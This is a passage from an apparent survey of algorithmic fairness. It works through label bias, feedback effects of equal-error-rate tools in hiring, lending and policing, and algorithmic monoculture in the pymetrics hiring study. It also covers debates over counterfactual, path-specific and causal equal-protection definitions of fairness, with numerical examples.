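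*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the hospital case to study which facts a tool should use when its label is biased. The usual advice is to use every fact that improves the prediction, but a fact may do so only because it is connected with how the labels were produced.

Label bias in arrests is harder to check than label bias in health costs. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with blood tests, but a court has no independent measure of the crimes a defendant committed without getting caught. The example above assumes that both groups offend equally often, and the COMPAS data cannot show whether that is true in Broward County.

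### Ten rounds of equal error rates

Even if the labels are reliable, a decision can change the people it affects. Suppose members of two groups apply for similar jobs every year. Getting a job gives a person experience, which raises their chance of being qualified the next year by five percentage points. A refusal lowers it by five points because skills fade. In both groups, the employers' tool approves 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, so it satisfies equalized odds.

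At the start, 60% of Group A and 40% of Group B are qualified. Of every 100 people in Group A, the tool approves 48 of the 60 who are qualified and 8 of the 40 who are not, or 56 in all. Those 56 gain five points and the other 44 lose five, so the group's average rises to 60.6%. Of every 100 people in Group B, the tool approves 32 of the 40 who are qualified and 12 of the 60 who are not, or 44 in all, so the group's average falls to 39.4%.

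In general, if a share p of a group is qualified this year, the share next year is:

p + 0.05 × [(0.2 + 0.6p) − (0.8 − 0.6p)] = p + 0.06(p − 0.5)

The first term in the square brackets is the share of the group that the tool approves, and the second is the share it refuses. A group that starts above 50% therefore moves up, a group that starts below 50% moves down, and the gap between them grows by 6% a round. (The formula ignores the few people whose chance would pass 0% or 100%.)

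| | Group A qualified | Group B qualified | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 |
| After 1 round | 60.6% | 39.4% | 21.2 |
| After 5 rounds | 63.4% | 36.6% | 26.8 |
| After 10 rounds | 67.9% | 32.1% | 35.8 |

An auditor who tested the tool every year would always find a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Those rates would not show that the gap had nearly doubled.

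The result depends on how approvals and refusals affect people. If refusals did no harm, the gap would still grow, but by 3% a round. If the government retrained everyone who was refused, and retraining helped more than a job, the gap would shrink. Error rates can be equal in all of these cases, so an auditor who wants to know whether a tool will widen a gap has to find out how it affects people's later prospects. This doesn't settle whether widening an existing disadvantage is a distinct wrong.

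In this example, approving the same share of each group would keep the gap at 20 points, because both groups would gain or lose the same amount on average. This holds only because a job helps unqualified people as much as qualified ones, whereas a loan can leave a borrower worse off.

### When more loans do harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a lender whose decisions change people's credit scores. A person's score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. For someone with a probability ρ of repaying, the expected change from getting a loan is:

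Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

Here c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the (negative) change from defaulting. The model includes three lenders. The first maximizes profit without a fairness constraint, the second maximizes profit while lending to the same share of each group, and the third maximizes profit while keeping true positive rates equal across groups. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the results do not cover the full criterion.

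Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. On average, a loan then helps borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 67%. The lender earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses four on each default, so it profits on average only when the chance of repaying is above 80%. Of every 100 members of the disadvantaged group, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. Another group is ten times as large, and of every 100 members, 80 have a 90% chance and 20 have a 40% chance.

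| The lender's policy | Loans per 100 members of the small group | Average change in the small group's scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum profit | 20 | +7.0 |
| Greatest benefit to the small group | 50 | +8.5 |
| Equal lending rates | 80 | −3.5 |
| Equal true positive rates | 85 | −5.6 |

The lender does not want to give up profitable loans in the large group, so it meets each fairness requirement by lending more in the small one. Equal lending rates require 80 loans there, 30 of them to people who will probably default. Equal true positive rates require even more, because 90% of those in the large group who would repay get a loan, and the lender can match this in the small group only by lending to 35 people with a 40% chance of repaying.

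Liu and colleagues prove that either requirement can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. They assume that banks are cautious enough that any loan profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. On that assumption, a bank that only maximizes profit never lowers the group's average, though it may lend too little.

Neither requirement is always better than the other. Equal true positive rates can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it cared only about profit. This can happen when the group is very unequal internally, so that the bank already lends to a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's. Both requirements are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how many members of the disadvantaged group would repay, because it then starts out lending them too little.

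The paper also reports that simulations with credit scores from 2003 agree with the theory. But the model covers only one round of lending, treats a refusal as harmless, and measures how people are doing by their credit scores. Someone who borrows to pay for urgent medical treatment may be glad of the loan even if their score falls.

Liu and colleagues suggest instead raising the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, a lender that could afford the loss would make 50 loans and give up 15 units of profit for every 100 members of the small group. But the lender must know how a loan would affect each kind of borrower, which a table of errors does not show.

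Later work is more favourable to fairness requirements. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare policies that put different weights on fairness, judging each by the population it produces. A fairer policy usually costs a lender money at first. But if it improves the prospects of the people it accepts, the lender may later do better than it would have with a less fair policy. They prove that a high enough weight on the worst-off group produces this later gain if accepting the group's members at the lender's break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them would.

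When a decision maker's loss is measured by its mistakes, a tool can become more accurate because applicants are worse off, since people who become clearly unqualified are easy to classify. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that a gain for the decision maker is not necessarily a gain for the people it judges.

### Patrols and crime records

Predictions can also change the records that people later use to test them. Liu and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Ensign and colleagues about feedback loops in policing, where police watch high-crime neighbourhoods more closely and so record more crime in them. Ensign and colleagues modelled this with an urn in which drawing a ball of one colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again.

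Suppose a city has two districts with equal amounts of crime, and each patrol records crime in proportion to how much there is in its district. For historical reasons, 60% of patrols go to the north, so 60% of recorded crime is there too. If police divide each year's patrols according to the previous year's records, the north will keep getting 60% of them, even though the police respond only to data.

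A small real difference in crime can also lead to a large difference in patrols. If the north has 10% more crime than the south and the police start with equal patrols, the ratio of northern to southern patrols rises by 10% a year. After ten years, 72% of patrols go to the north, although only 52% of the crime happens there.

A model that forecast recorded crime in this city would look accurate every year, because the patrols would produce the records it had predicted. If courts used those records to score defendants, northerners would have higher scores, and the scores could be calibrated for new arrests as long as the patrols stayed where they were. An auditor could detect the problem by sending some patrols to random places, or by using crime reports from the public, provided people in both districts are equally likely to report a crime.

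### The same applicant, rejected everywhere

Many organizations may use the same tool or similar ones, so a person's prospects depend on the combined effect of their decisions. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrariness in a single decision is usually not a moral problem. If one employer turns down a good applicant for no good reason, the applicant can try another. But if every employer relies on the same algorithm, or on different algorithms trained on the same data, a quirk in the algorithm or the data may exclude the applicant from much of the job market. Creel and Hellman call this *systemic exclusion*, and think it is wrong because it closes off so many opportunities without justification.

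Suppose five employers each use a tool with a false negative rate of 20% for every group. If the tools' errors are independent, a qualified applicant has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being rejected by all five. If the employers share one tool, the chance is 1 in 5. Each employer's error rates are the same in both cases, so auditing each employer separately would not reveal the difference.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which Creel also co-wrote, is the first study to follow real applicants across many employers that used the same vendor. It uses data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

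Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applicants don't get a recommendation. The researchers count them as rejected, because employers with thousands of applications are unlikely to look at them again.

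### Black and Asian applicants at pymetrics

The researchers tested for *adverse impact*, using a standard from US employment law. A position has adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Unlike equalized odds or calibration, this test compares selection rates and ignores whether applicants are qualified.

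When the researchers combined all the applications, they found that the tools had recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of black applicants. Every other group's rate was above four fifths of the white rate. An earlier analysis by researchers from pymetrics had also combined the data and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

The position-by-position results were worse:

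| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tested positions with adverse impact | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most selected one | 29,320 | 11,513 |
| Those extra recommendations as a share of the group's applications | 3.8% | 7.5% |

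The shortfall is larger for Asian applicants only because they submitted far more applications. The researchers' Stanford HAI summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, describes the 15% and 26% figures as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.

Combining the data hid these disparities because different positions favoured different groups. Stanford HAI gives the hypothetical example of a tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 70% of black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, and 50% of white applicants for each. If each group applies in equal numbers for the two kinds of job, the overall rate is 50% for both races. But in finance, the tool recommends black applicants only three fifths as often as white applicants.

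US guidelines tell employers to assess each job separately. But New York City, which passed a law on hiring algorithms in 2021, lets vendors supply data from many employers for a bias audit. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's sample calculation appears to merge all of this data.

The researchers had no information about how well applicants would have done the jobs, so the shortfall is not a count of qualified people whom the tools wrongly rejected, and nobody could use these data to test for equal error rates or calibration. Adverse impact can start a legal investigation without showing that an employer did anything illegal. On the other hand, the researchers probably missed some cases, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and they left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did.

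### How often applicants failed everywhere

The researchers had to link each person's applications across employers to study repeated rejection. About 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them. If the four decisions were independent, only about 3% would be rejected all four times at the average rejection rate. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, which is also more than expected by chance.

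One reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other positions. Another is that 42 of its models served more than one company, although few applicants were assessed by the same model twice.

About 35,700 people applied to exactly four positions, so 10% of them is roughly 3,600 people. Only 522 applied to exactly ten, so 4% of them is about 21. Because 84% of applicants applied only once, we cannot tell from the data whether pymetrics would have rejected them repeatedly.

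It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor. Independent employers would reject some people repeatedly too, because some applicants are less suitable than others. Bommasani and colleagues compare the pattern with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as one would expect if each company had decided independently. But Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be similarly appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, so the experiment is a weak guide to how often independent employers would reject the same real person.

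The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people do not apply for every job. If they applied only to positions connected with their earlier choices through shared applicants, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

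This supports part of Creel and Hellman's concern, because people screened by one vendor are rejected repeatedly more often than independent decisions would predict. Their argument also requires the rejections to be *arbitrary*. That depends on whether the games identify people who would be good at the job, which the data do not measure. An auditor looking for both problems at pymetrics would have to separate the data by position to find adverse impact and link each person's applications to find repeated rejection.

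### Whether an algorithm can be fair at all

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks that problems like these reflect a mistake about what can be fair. If "fair" describes a model's statistical properties, it has little to do with what happens to people. The word could instead describe the whole system of decisions, including the officials who use the model and the rules they follow, but then nobody could establish fairness by examining the model alone.

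One of his examples is Kentucky, where judges began to use risk scores when setting bail. A study by Megan Stevenson found that white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the scores by releasing more people, while judges in more racially mixed urban counties changed their practice less. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races, and the scores were no more biased than the judges. An audit of the scores would not have predicted the racial gap, because the gap depended on where judges took the scores seriously.

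Narayanan also thinks that comparing groups distracts from harms that everyone suffers. Even with equal error rates, COMPAS would have helped courts jail people for crimes they had not committed. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people at extremely high risk of serious crime, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such people.

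Makers of hiring tools advertise bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its tools predict job performance. Employers use these tools mostly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in retail and call centres. If it is demeaning to have to impress a machine by playing a game, poorer people bear most of that burden. An auditor who compares only the people who took the test will not detect this disparity.

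These are good reasons not to call a model fair because it passed a statistical test, but they are weaker reasons to stop measuring. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital tool by checking calibration by race, as earlier auditors might have done, but with illness instead of cost as the outcome. The manufacturer then helped them develop a less biased version. The pymetrics researchers found disparities by comparing selection rates in the ordinary way for each position, and Stevenson used records of Kentucky judges' decisions to learn what the judges were doing.

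Better measurement need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests a method for identifying the least biased of several possible labels. In the hospital case, the method needed a sample of only 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels.

Narayanan accepts much of this. He considers error rates a meaningful diagnostic of discrimination in the wider system, which is close to Fleisher's view of the criteria as evidence. He also wants more measurement of things like the cost of detention. The phrase "category error" therefore overstates his disagreement with people who use fairness tests carefully. It applies better to engineers who treat equal error rates as a constraint to satisfy and investigate no further.

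Narayanan is more convincing about the limits of measurement in cases like Amazon's free same-day delivery. In 2016, reporters found that the service reached less than half as large a share of black residents as of white ones. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods for efficiency and cost. Segregation and unequal incomes probably explain much of the gap, and the reporters could not determine by measurement how much of it a delivery company should close. Narayanan thinks the public should settle that question through democratic politics, and that scholars can contribute mainly by changing people's minds.

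## Causal and counterfactual definitions of fairness

Hardt and colleagues proved that very different situations can produce the same statistics. Their argument can be applied to two situations in lending. In the first, two groups repay loans at different rates, and the lender's score combines an applicant's financial record with the language they speak at home, which is useful only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the second, group affects wealth, wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, and the score is the applicant's wealth. The first score looks like profiling, while the second does not seem directly discriminatory.

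Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that both stories would give identical results. In each, 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay, and people with the same group and outcome have the same spread of scores. Both scores violate equalized odds, and both can be corrected by lowering every score in one group and raising every score in the other by a fixed amount. In the first story this correction removes the influence of group on the score, but in the second it introduces one. An auditor who sees only scores, outcomes and groups must give both lenders the same verdict, and can tell them apart only by knowing how the variables influence one another.

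### Changing a person's group in a model

A causal model uses variables, arrows and equations to show which variables influence which, and how. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use a version from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It contains observable variables, such as race and income, and background variables, which represent other influences and are not caused by any observable variable. Each observable variable has an equation that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. An arrow from race to income means that race appears in the equation for income.

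Suppose that A is 1 for members of an advantaged race and 0 for members of a disadvantaged one, and that a person's yearly income, in thousands of dollars, is:

income = 30 + 10A + U

Here U stands for everything else that affects income. An applicant with A = 0 earns 38. Working out what they would have earned as a member of the other race takes three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors. Since 38 = 30 + 0 + U, their U is 8.
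2. Change the attribute from A = 0 to A = 1, leaving U as it is.
3. Predict again. The income becomes 30 + 10 + 8 = 48.

A lender that requires an income of 45 refuses this applicant but would have accepted them had their race been different. The rule therefore violates *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person's prediction be the same had their protected attribute been different, according to the causal model. Write X for the other facts about the person, and Ŷ(a′) for the prediction after someone changes the attribute to a′ in the model. For every possible prediction y and every value a′, the definition requires:

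Pr(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The definition uses probabilities because the known facts about a person often leave several values of U possible.

A lender that accepted everyone with a U of at least 7 would pass the test. It would accept the applicant who earns 38 and refuse an applicant from the advantaged race who earns 46 but has a U of only 6, whereas the original rule does the opposite. The new rule sets an income cut-off of 37 for the disadvantaged race and 47 for the advantaged race, so the lender has to know each applicant's race to apply it. More generally, Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence.

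"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. In a simple linear model, an insurer that uses both race and colour can separate the two reasons for buying a red car, and its prices are counterfactually fair.

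Kusner and colleagues apply the test to individuals because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If changing race would cause half of a lender's applicants to be refused loans and the other half to be granted them, the average effect would be zero even though race decided every application. Anthis and Veitch (2023) say in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that American courts reason similarly. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), for instance, the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity was not enough to prove discrimination in death sentences, and asked for evidence that race had played a part.

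### When the outcome itself is unfair

Even a perfect predictor may violate counterfactual fairness. Suppose customers' prejudice makes business owners of one race more likely to fail and default. A lender that predicted every default correctly would refuse some people who would have repaid had their race been different. Kusner and colleagues think the lender should instead predict the closest thing to repayment that race does not influence. They add that the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity then becomes irrelevant, since both criteria compare predictions with an outcome that the lender should not use.

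The conflict disappears only for someone who accepts that advice, but the owner who follows it may actually default and end up in debt. Silva (2024) takes this objection seriously in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, although he was one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness. He suggests that a lender could use an ordinary risk estimate to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by a counterfactually fair score. Governments or charities could also cover some of the losses that other people's prejudice would otherwise impose on the borrower. These proposals are sensible, but they concern who should bear the risk, and a lender needs an accurate estimate of that risk to carry them out.

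Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. They thought that race and sex influenced all of these, so they could not use the earlier grades or test scores directly. One of their fair models assumes that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, affects every grade and score and does not depend on race or sex. The other subtracts the part of each student's earlier grades and test score that race and sex predict, and uses what remains.

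| Facts used to predict first-year grades | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| Everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Grades and test score only | 0.894 |
| Grades and test score, adjusted for race and sex | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models were at most 6% less accurate than the best unfair one. But the experiment assumes that race does not affect knowledge. If some students know less because they went to poorer schools, the inferred knowledge is not counterfactually fair either.

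### Fair and unfair paths

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of a protected attribute on a decision, which is sometimes too strict. A tool that screens for breast cancer, for example, should presumably give men and women different scores. Under *path-specific fairness*, an attribute may influence a decision along some causal paths but not others. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) developed versions of this definition.

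Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, illustrate the idea with college admissions. Race affects an applicant's educational opportunities, which affect how well prepared the applicant is and, in turn, their test score. Opportunities also affect the score directly, for instance because some applicants can pay for coaching. A college might accept the influence of race through preparation but not through coaching.

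Suppose opportunities are 2 for the disadvantaged race and 4 for the other. Preparation is ten times opportunities plus a personal factor, and the test score is preparation plus five times opportunities. An applicant from the disadvantaged race has a personal factor of 20.

| | Preparation | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual applicant | 40 | 50 |
| Race changed along every path | 60 | 80 |
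| Race changed only along the coaching path | 40 | 60 |

The last row uses the new opportunities in the equation for the test score but keeps the old preparation. If the college requires a score of 55, it refuses this applicant but would have admitted them had their race changed only along the coaching path, so the decision is unfair. If the college could measure preparation directly and required 45, it would refuse the applicant with or without that change. That rule satisfies path-specific fairness but violates counterfactual fairness, because changing race along every path would raise preparation to 60.

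Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) use similar ideas in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* to tell Hardt's two stories apart. They call a variable *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it but people accept it as a fair basis for decisions. If wealth is resolving, race affects the second lender's score only in an acceptable way, whereas the first lender's use of language is not justified in this way. They also distinguish an attribute such as race from its *proxies*, such as a name or a photograph, which are often all that an algorithm receives.

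One can also use paths to divide up a disparity after the fact. In a 2022 survey of causal fairness, Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish three parts. The direct part comes from the attribute itself, the indirect part passes through things that the attribute influences, and the spurious part comes from things that go with the attribute but that it does not cause. Suppose a lender's score is 3A + 0.5 × income + 0.4 × age. Race raises the advantaged group's income by 10. That group also happens to be ten years older on average, because more of the other group are recent immigrants. Its average score is then 12 points higher:

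| Part of the gap | Source | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The lender's bonus for race | 3 |
| Indirect | Race affects income, and income affects the score | 5 |
| Spurious | Age differs between the groups but does not depend on race | 4 |

Counterfactual fairness rules out the first two parts, which total 8 points, but permits the other 4 because changing an applicant's race would not change their age.

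### Who decides which paths are unfair

The equations do not determine which causal paths are acceptable. Kilbertus, in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), leaves that choice to the model's builders and those with a stake in the decision, and describes it as a deliberate judgement. Silva takes the same view of the choice of which attributes to protect.

The judgement can decide the result. Suppose everyone agrees that race affects where the police patrol, that patrols affect arrests, and that a bail tool uses prior arrests. The tool will pass if an official marks the arrest record as resolving because he considers it a fair basis for bail, but it will fail if a critic declines to do so because she thinks the record mostly reflects the patrols, even though neither is mistaken about the causes. The method lets a vendor mark everything its tool uses as acceptable,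 so it matters a good deal whether the vendor, a court or a legislature makes the choice. Some philosophers would avoid sorting paths by imagining a world without the past injustice instead of imagining the person with a different race.

### Causal equal protection

In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) combine causal models with the concern about mistakes that motivates equalized odds. They argue that fairness depends on each individual's risk of a mistake rather than on each group's error rates.

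Their first case is a jury that convicts black defendants more readily than white ones. Suppose 20 innocent white defendants stand trial on ambiguous evidence, and the jury convicts 4. Prosecutors charge black people on weaker evidence, so 50 innocent black defendants stand trial, of whom 20 face ambiguous evidence and 30 face almost none. The jury convicts 10 of the 20 and none of the 30. The false positive rate is 20% for both races, but an innocent defendant who faces ambiguous evidence has a 50% risk of conviction if black and a 20% risk if white. In Hedden's coin example, by contrast, nobody's risk would change if they moved to the other room.

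It is less obvious which facts about a person to hold fixed when comparing risks. Di Bello and colleagues adapt an example by Beigang in which a tool predicts crime from age. In one country, Muslims are younger than Christians on average because many are recent immigrants, so the tool flags harmless Muslims more often than harmless Christians. But a harmless Muslim would have faced the same risk as a Christian of the same age, so Di Bello and colleagues conclude that the tool is not unfair to Muslims.

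Now suppose that a tool predicts crime from income, and that employers discriminate against a minority. A harmless member of the minority has the same risk of being flagged as anyone else with the same income. Comparing this person with others on the same income seems wrong in this case, because without the discrimination they would probably have earned more and been less likely to be flagged.

Di Bello and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of causation. Religion does not determine a person's age, so age should stay fixed when we imagine them with a different religion, but minority status affects income, so income should change with it. Their principle, *causal equal protection*, is that nobody should face a greater risk of a false positive or false negative than others *because* of a protected characteristic. Fair equality of chances, which Loi also helped to develop,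 leads to a different conclusion about religion.

The principle does not depend on whether a causal path is objectionable in itself. Suppose members of one race earn less only because their culture places little value on well-paid careers. Di Bello and colleagues think it would be unfair to predict crime from income in this society, because harmless members of that race face a greater risk of being flagged. Someone who looks for unjust causal paths might find nothing wrong with the prediction.

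Causal equal protection also differs from counterfactual fairness because it compares people with the same outcome. Suppose discrimination leaves some people poorer and therefore more likely to commit crimes, and a court convicts a man because a bullet in his home matches one from the crime scene. If he had been of another race, he might not have committed the crime, so the conviction violates counterfactual fairness. But an innocent man's risk of conviction would have been the same whatever his race, so causal equal protection allows the conviction.

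A bullet is *diagnostic* evidence, meaning that the crime caused it to be there, while income is *predictive* evidence, because it comes before the crime and helps cause it. Di Bello and colleagues think this difference matters when race distorts the evidence. Suppose a match for the bullet is found in the homes of 90% of guilty people, 1% of innocent white people and 2% of innocent black people, who more often own guns because they live in more dangerous areas. A match is then 90 times as likely if a white defendant is guilty than if they are innocent, but only 45 times as likely for a black defendant. A court can correct for this distortion by giving the match less weight against a black defendant. With income, it is hard to separate the useful information from the effects of discrimination, so making a tool fairer will usually make it less accurate.

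This creates a serious problem for bail decisions. The crimes a bail court wants to prevent have not happened yet, so they cannot have left diagnostic evidence. Income, housing and prior arrests may all be effects of race. A court that applied the principle strictly would have to give up much of its information or correct for race in ways that reduce accuracy, and Di Bello and colleagues do not say how much accuracy it should sacrifice.

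### A lottery for college places

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to causal definitions because of their consequences. They consider people who want a college to produce more graduates and to admit more students from an underrepresented race, but who disagree about how much the second aim matters. They prove that, for almost every possible population of applicants, a policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is worse by all these people's standards than another policy available to the college.

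In their example, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability. The applicant with the best chance of admission must have the same chance, on average, as the people they might have been in the other group. Since nobody has a higher chance, this is possible only if all of those people have that best chance too. If the applicant might have had any test score in the other group, then everyone in that group must have the best chance. So must everyone in the applicant's own group, because their chances must equal averages over people in the other group.

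The loss can be large. Suppose a college has 100 places and 500 applicants from each of two races. 200 applicants in the advantaged group and 100 in the underrepresented group are well prepared. Well-prepared students graduate 90% of the time, and the rest 40% of the time.

| | Lottery | Admitting 40 and 60 well-prepared students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students from the underrepresented group | 50 | 60 |
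| Graduates | 55 | 90 |

Adding information does not necessarily help. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could base admissions on age but still not on test scores.

The argument for a lottery fails if changing race would move everyone's score by the same amount. In the income example, race always adds 10, so separate cut-offs of 37 and 47 pass the test. One of Kusner and colleagues' two law school models makes a similar assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. The broader result also covers definitions that compare what would happen to people if the college admitted them. One of these, *counterfactual equalized odds*, requires the college to admit the same share of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those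 who would not. An analogous result holds for ordinary equalized odds, so the objection is not limited to causal definitions.

Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that a college should estimate the effects of its policies and choose the one with the best expected results, including for diversity. This is persuasive if fairness is valuable mainly for its results. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to let race influence admissions does not have the preferences the theorem assumes, and may accept fewer graduates to avoid this. But few people would probably accept a lottery for this reason, particularly when it also admits fewer students from the group the rule is supposed to protect.

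Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions is a partial reply. A college could make counterfactually fair predictions of students' grades and then set aside places for applicants from poorer backgrounds. The college would avoid the result as long as it did not require its final decisions to be counterfactually fair. Silva acknowledges that the original paper used "prediction" and "decision" loosely.

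### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that causal modeling adds little. Demographic parity requires the same distribution of predictions in each group, and anyone can check it without a causal model. In the income example, if U averages zero in both races, average incomes are 30 and 40. Subtracting each group's average from the incomes of 38 and 46 gives 8 and 6, the same values of U as before.

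"Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity", by Rosenblatt and Witter, offers two theorems. The first is that any counterfactually fair prediction satisfies demographic parity if the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. The second is that anyone can turn a prediction that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one by declaring the prediction itself to be the background factor. Rosenblatt and Witter also report that, in their experiments, two simple methods for achieving demographic parity did better than three methods for counterfactual fairness. Silva points out that one of those three just left out race and sex, which is almost the opposite of what Kusner and colleagues had proposed.

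Silva argues that neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other. For example, a lender that scored people by age alone would satisfy counterfactual fairness with respect to race if race did not affect age, but it would violate demographic parity if one racial group was older on average.

The other direction fails because a label does not make something a cause. The income equation assumes that the same U would affect a person's income whatever their race. But perhaps employers reward different talents in the two groups, so each person has one factor, U₀, for the income they would earn in the disadvantaged group and another, U₁, for the advantaged group. If the two factors are equally spread and follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ, the best estimate of the first applicant's income as a member of the other race is:

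40 + 8ρ

With the change of race, the applicant's income would on average be 48 if ρ is 1, but only 44 if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, subtracting the group averages still satisfies demographic parity, but it violates counterfactual fairness because the applicant's adjusted income would on average fall from 8 to 4. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody earns an income as a member of both groups. Silva concludes that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are equivalent only under strong causal assumptions, which Rosenblatt and Witter's second theorem introduces by definition.

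Anthis and Veitch state such assumptions openly and find that different causal stories support different statistical tests. They assume that the protected attribute and the true outcome do not influence each other, that nothing else in the model causes the attribute, and that no causal effects happen to cancel out exactly. Counterfactual fairness then comes to the following:

| How the data came to be biased | Example | Equivalent test |
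| --- | --- | --- |
| Group affects whether anyone records the outcome | Police record crimes by one race more often | Demographic parity |
| Group and outcome affect who enters the data | Wealth and illness affect who has a laboratory test | Equalized odds |
| Group and the predicting facts affect who enters the data | Race and finances affect who becomes a bank's customer | Calibration, in its weaker version |

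This gives some support to both sides of the COMPAS dispute, though not in the circumstances they were arguing about. If race affected only the recording of crimes, the right test would be demographic parity, which neither side proposed. If unequal opportunities also led the groups to offend at different rates, none of the three equivalences would apply.

Anthis and Veitch also show that counterfactual fairness need not reduce accuracy. In the bank example, the most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is also the most accurate prediction overall for a population without the selection bias. The same holds in the laboratory example if the illness is equally common in the biased data and in that population.

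### Causes that nobody measured

A causal model can also give the wrong answer because it leaves out a cause. In the income example, suppose race causes only 4 of the 10 points between the groups. The other 6 arise because more of the advantaged group live in a city with higher wages, for reasons unrelated to race. The lender has no record of where people live. The applicant who earns 38 would have earned 42 as a member of the other race, and the lender would have refused them either way. The two models fit the lender's data equally well but give different answers about whether it treated this applicant fairly.

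A related problem is that the data may cover only people who applied. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic imagined law school applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who manage to apply are exceptional, so their average scores may be the same as everyone else's. A model fitted to applicants would then estimate that the disability has no effect, and would rate the disabled applicants as ordinary candidates.

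Silva replies that counterfactual fairness can recognize exceptional candidates. Suppose two people score 70, one with the disability and one without. The first would have scored 85 without it, and the second would have scored 55 with it. A prediction based on the average of each person's two scores gives them 77.5 and 62.5, which favours the first. This answers the charge that the definition itself is at fault, but it does not help a school that knows only its own applicants, because the school would need another source for the scores of 85 and 55.

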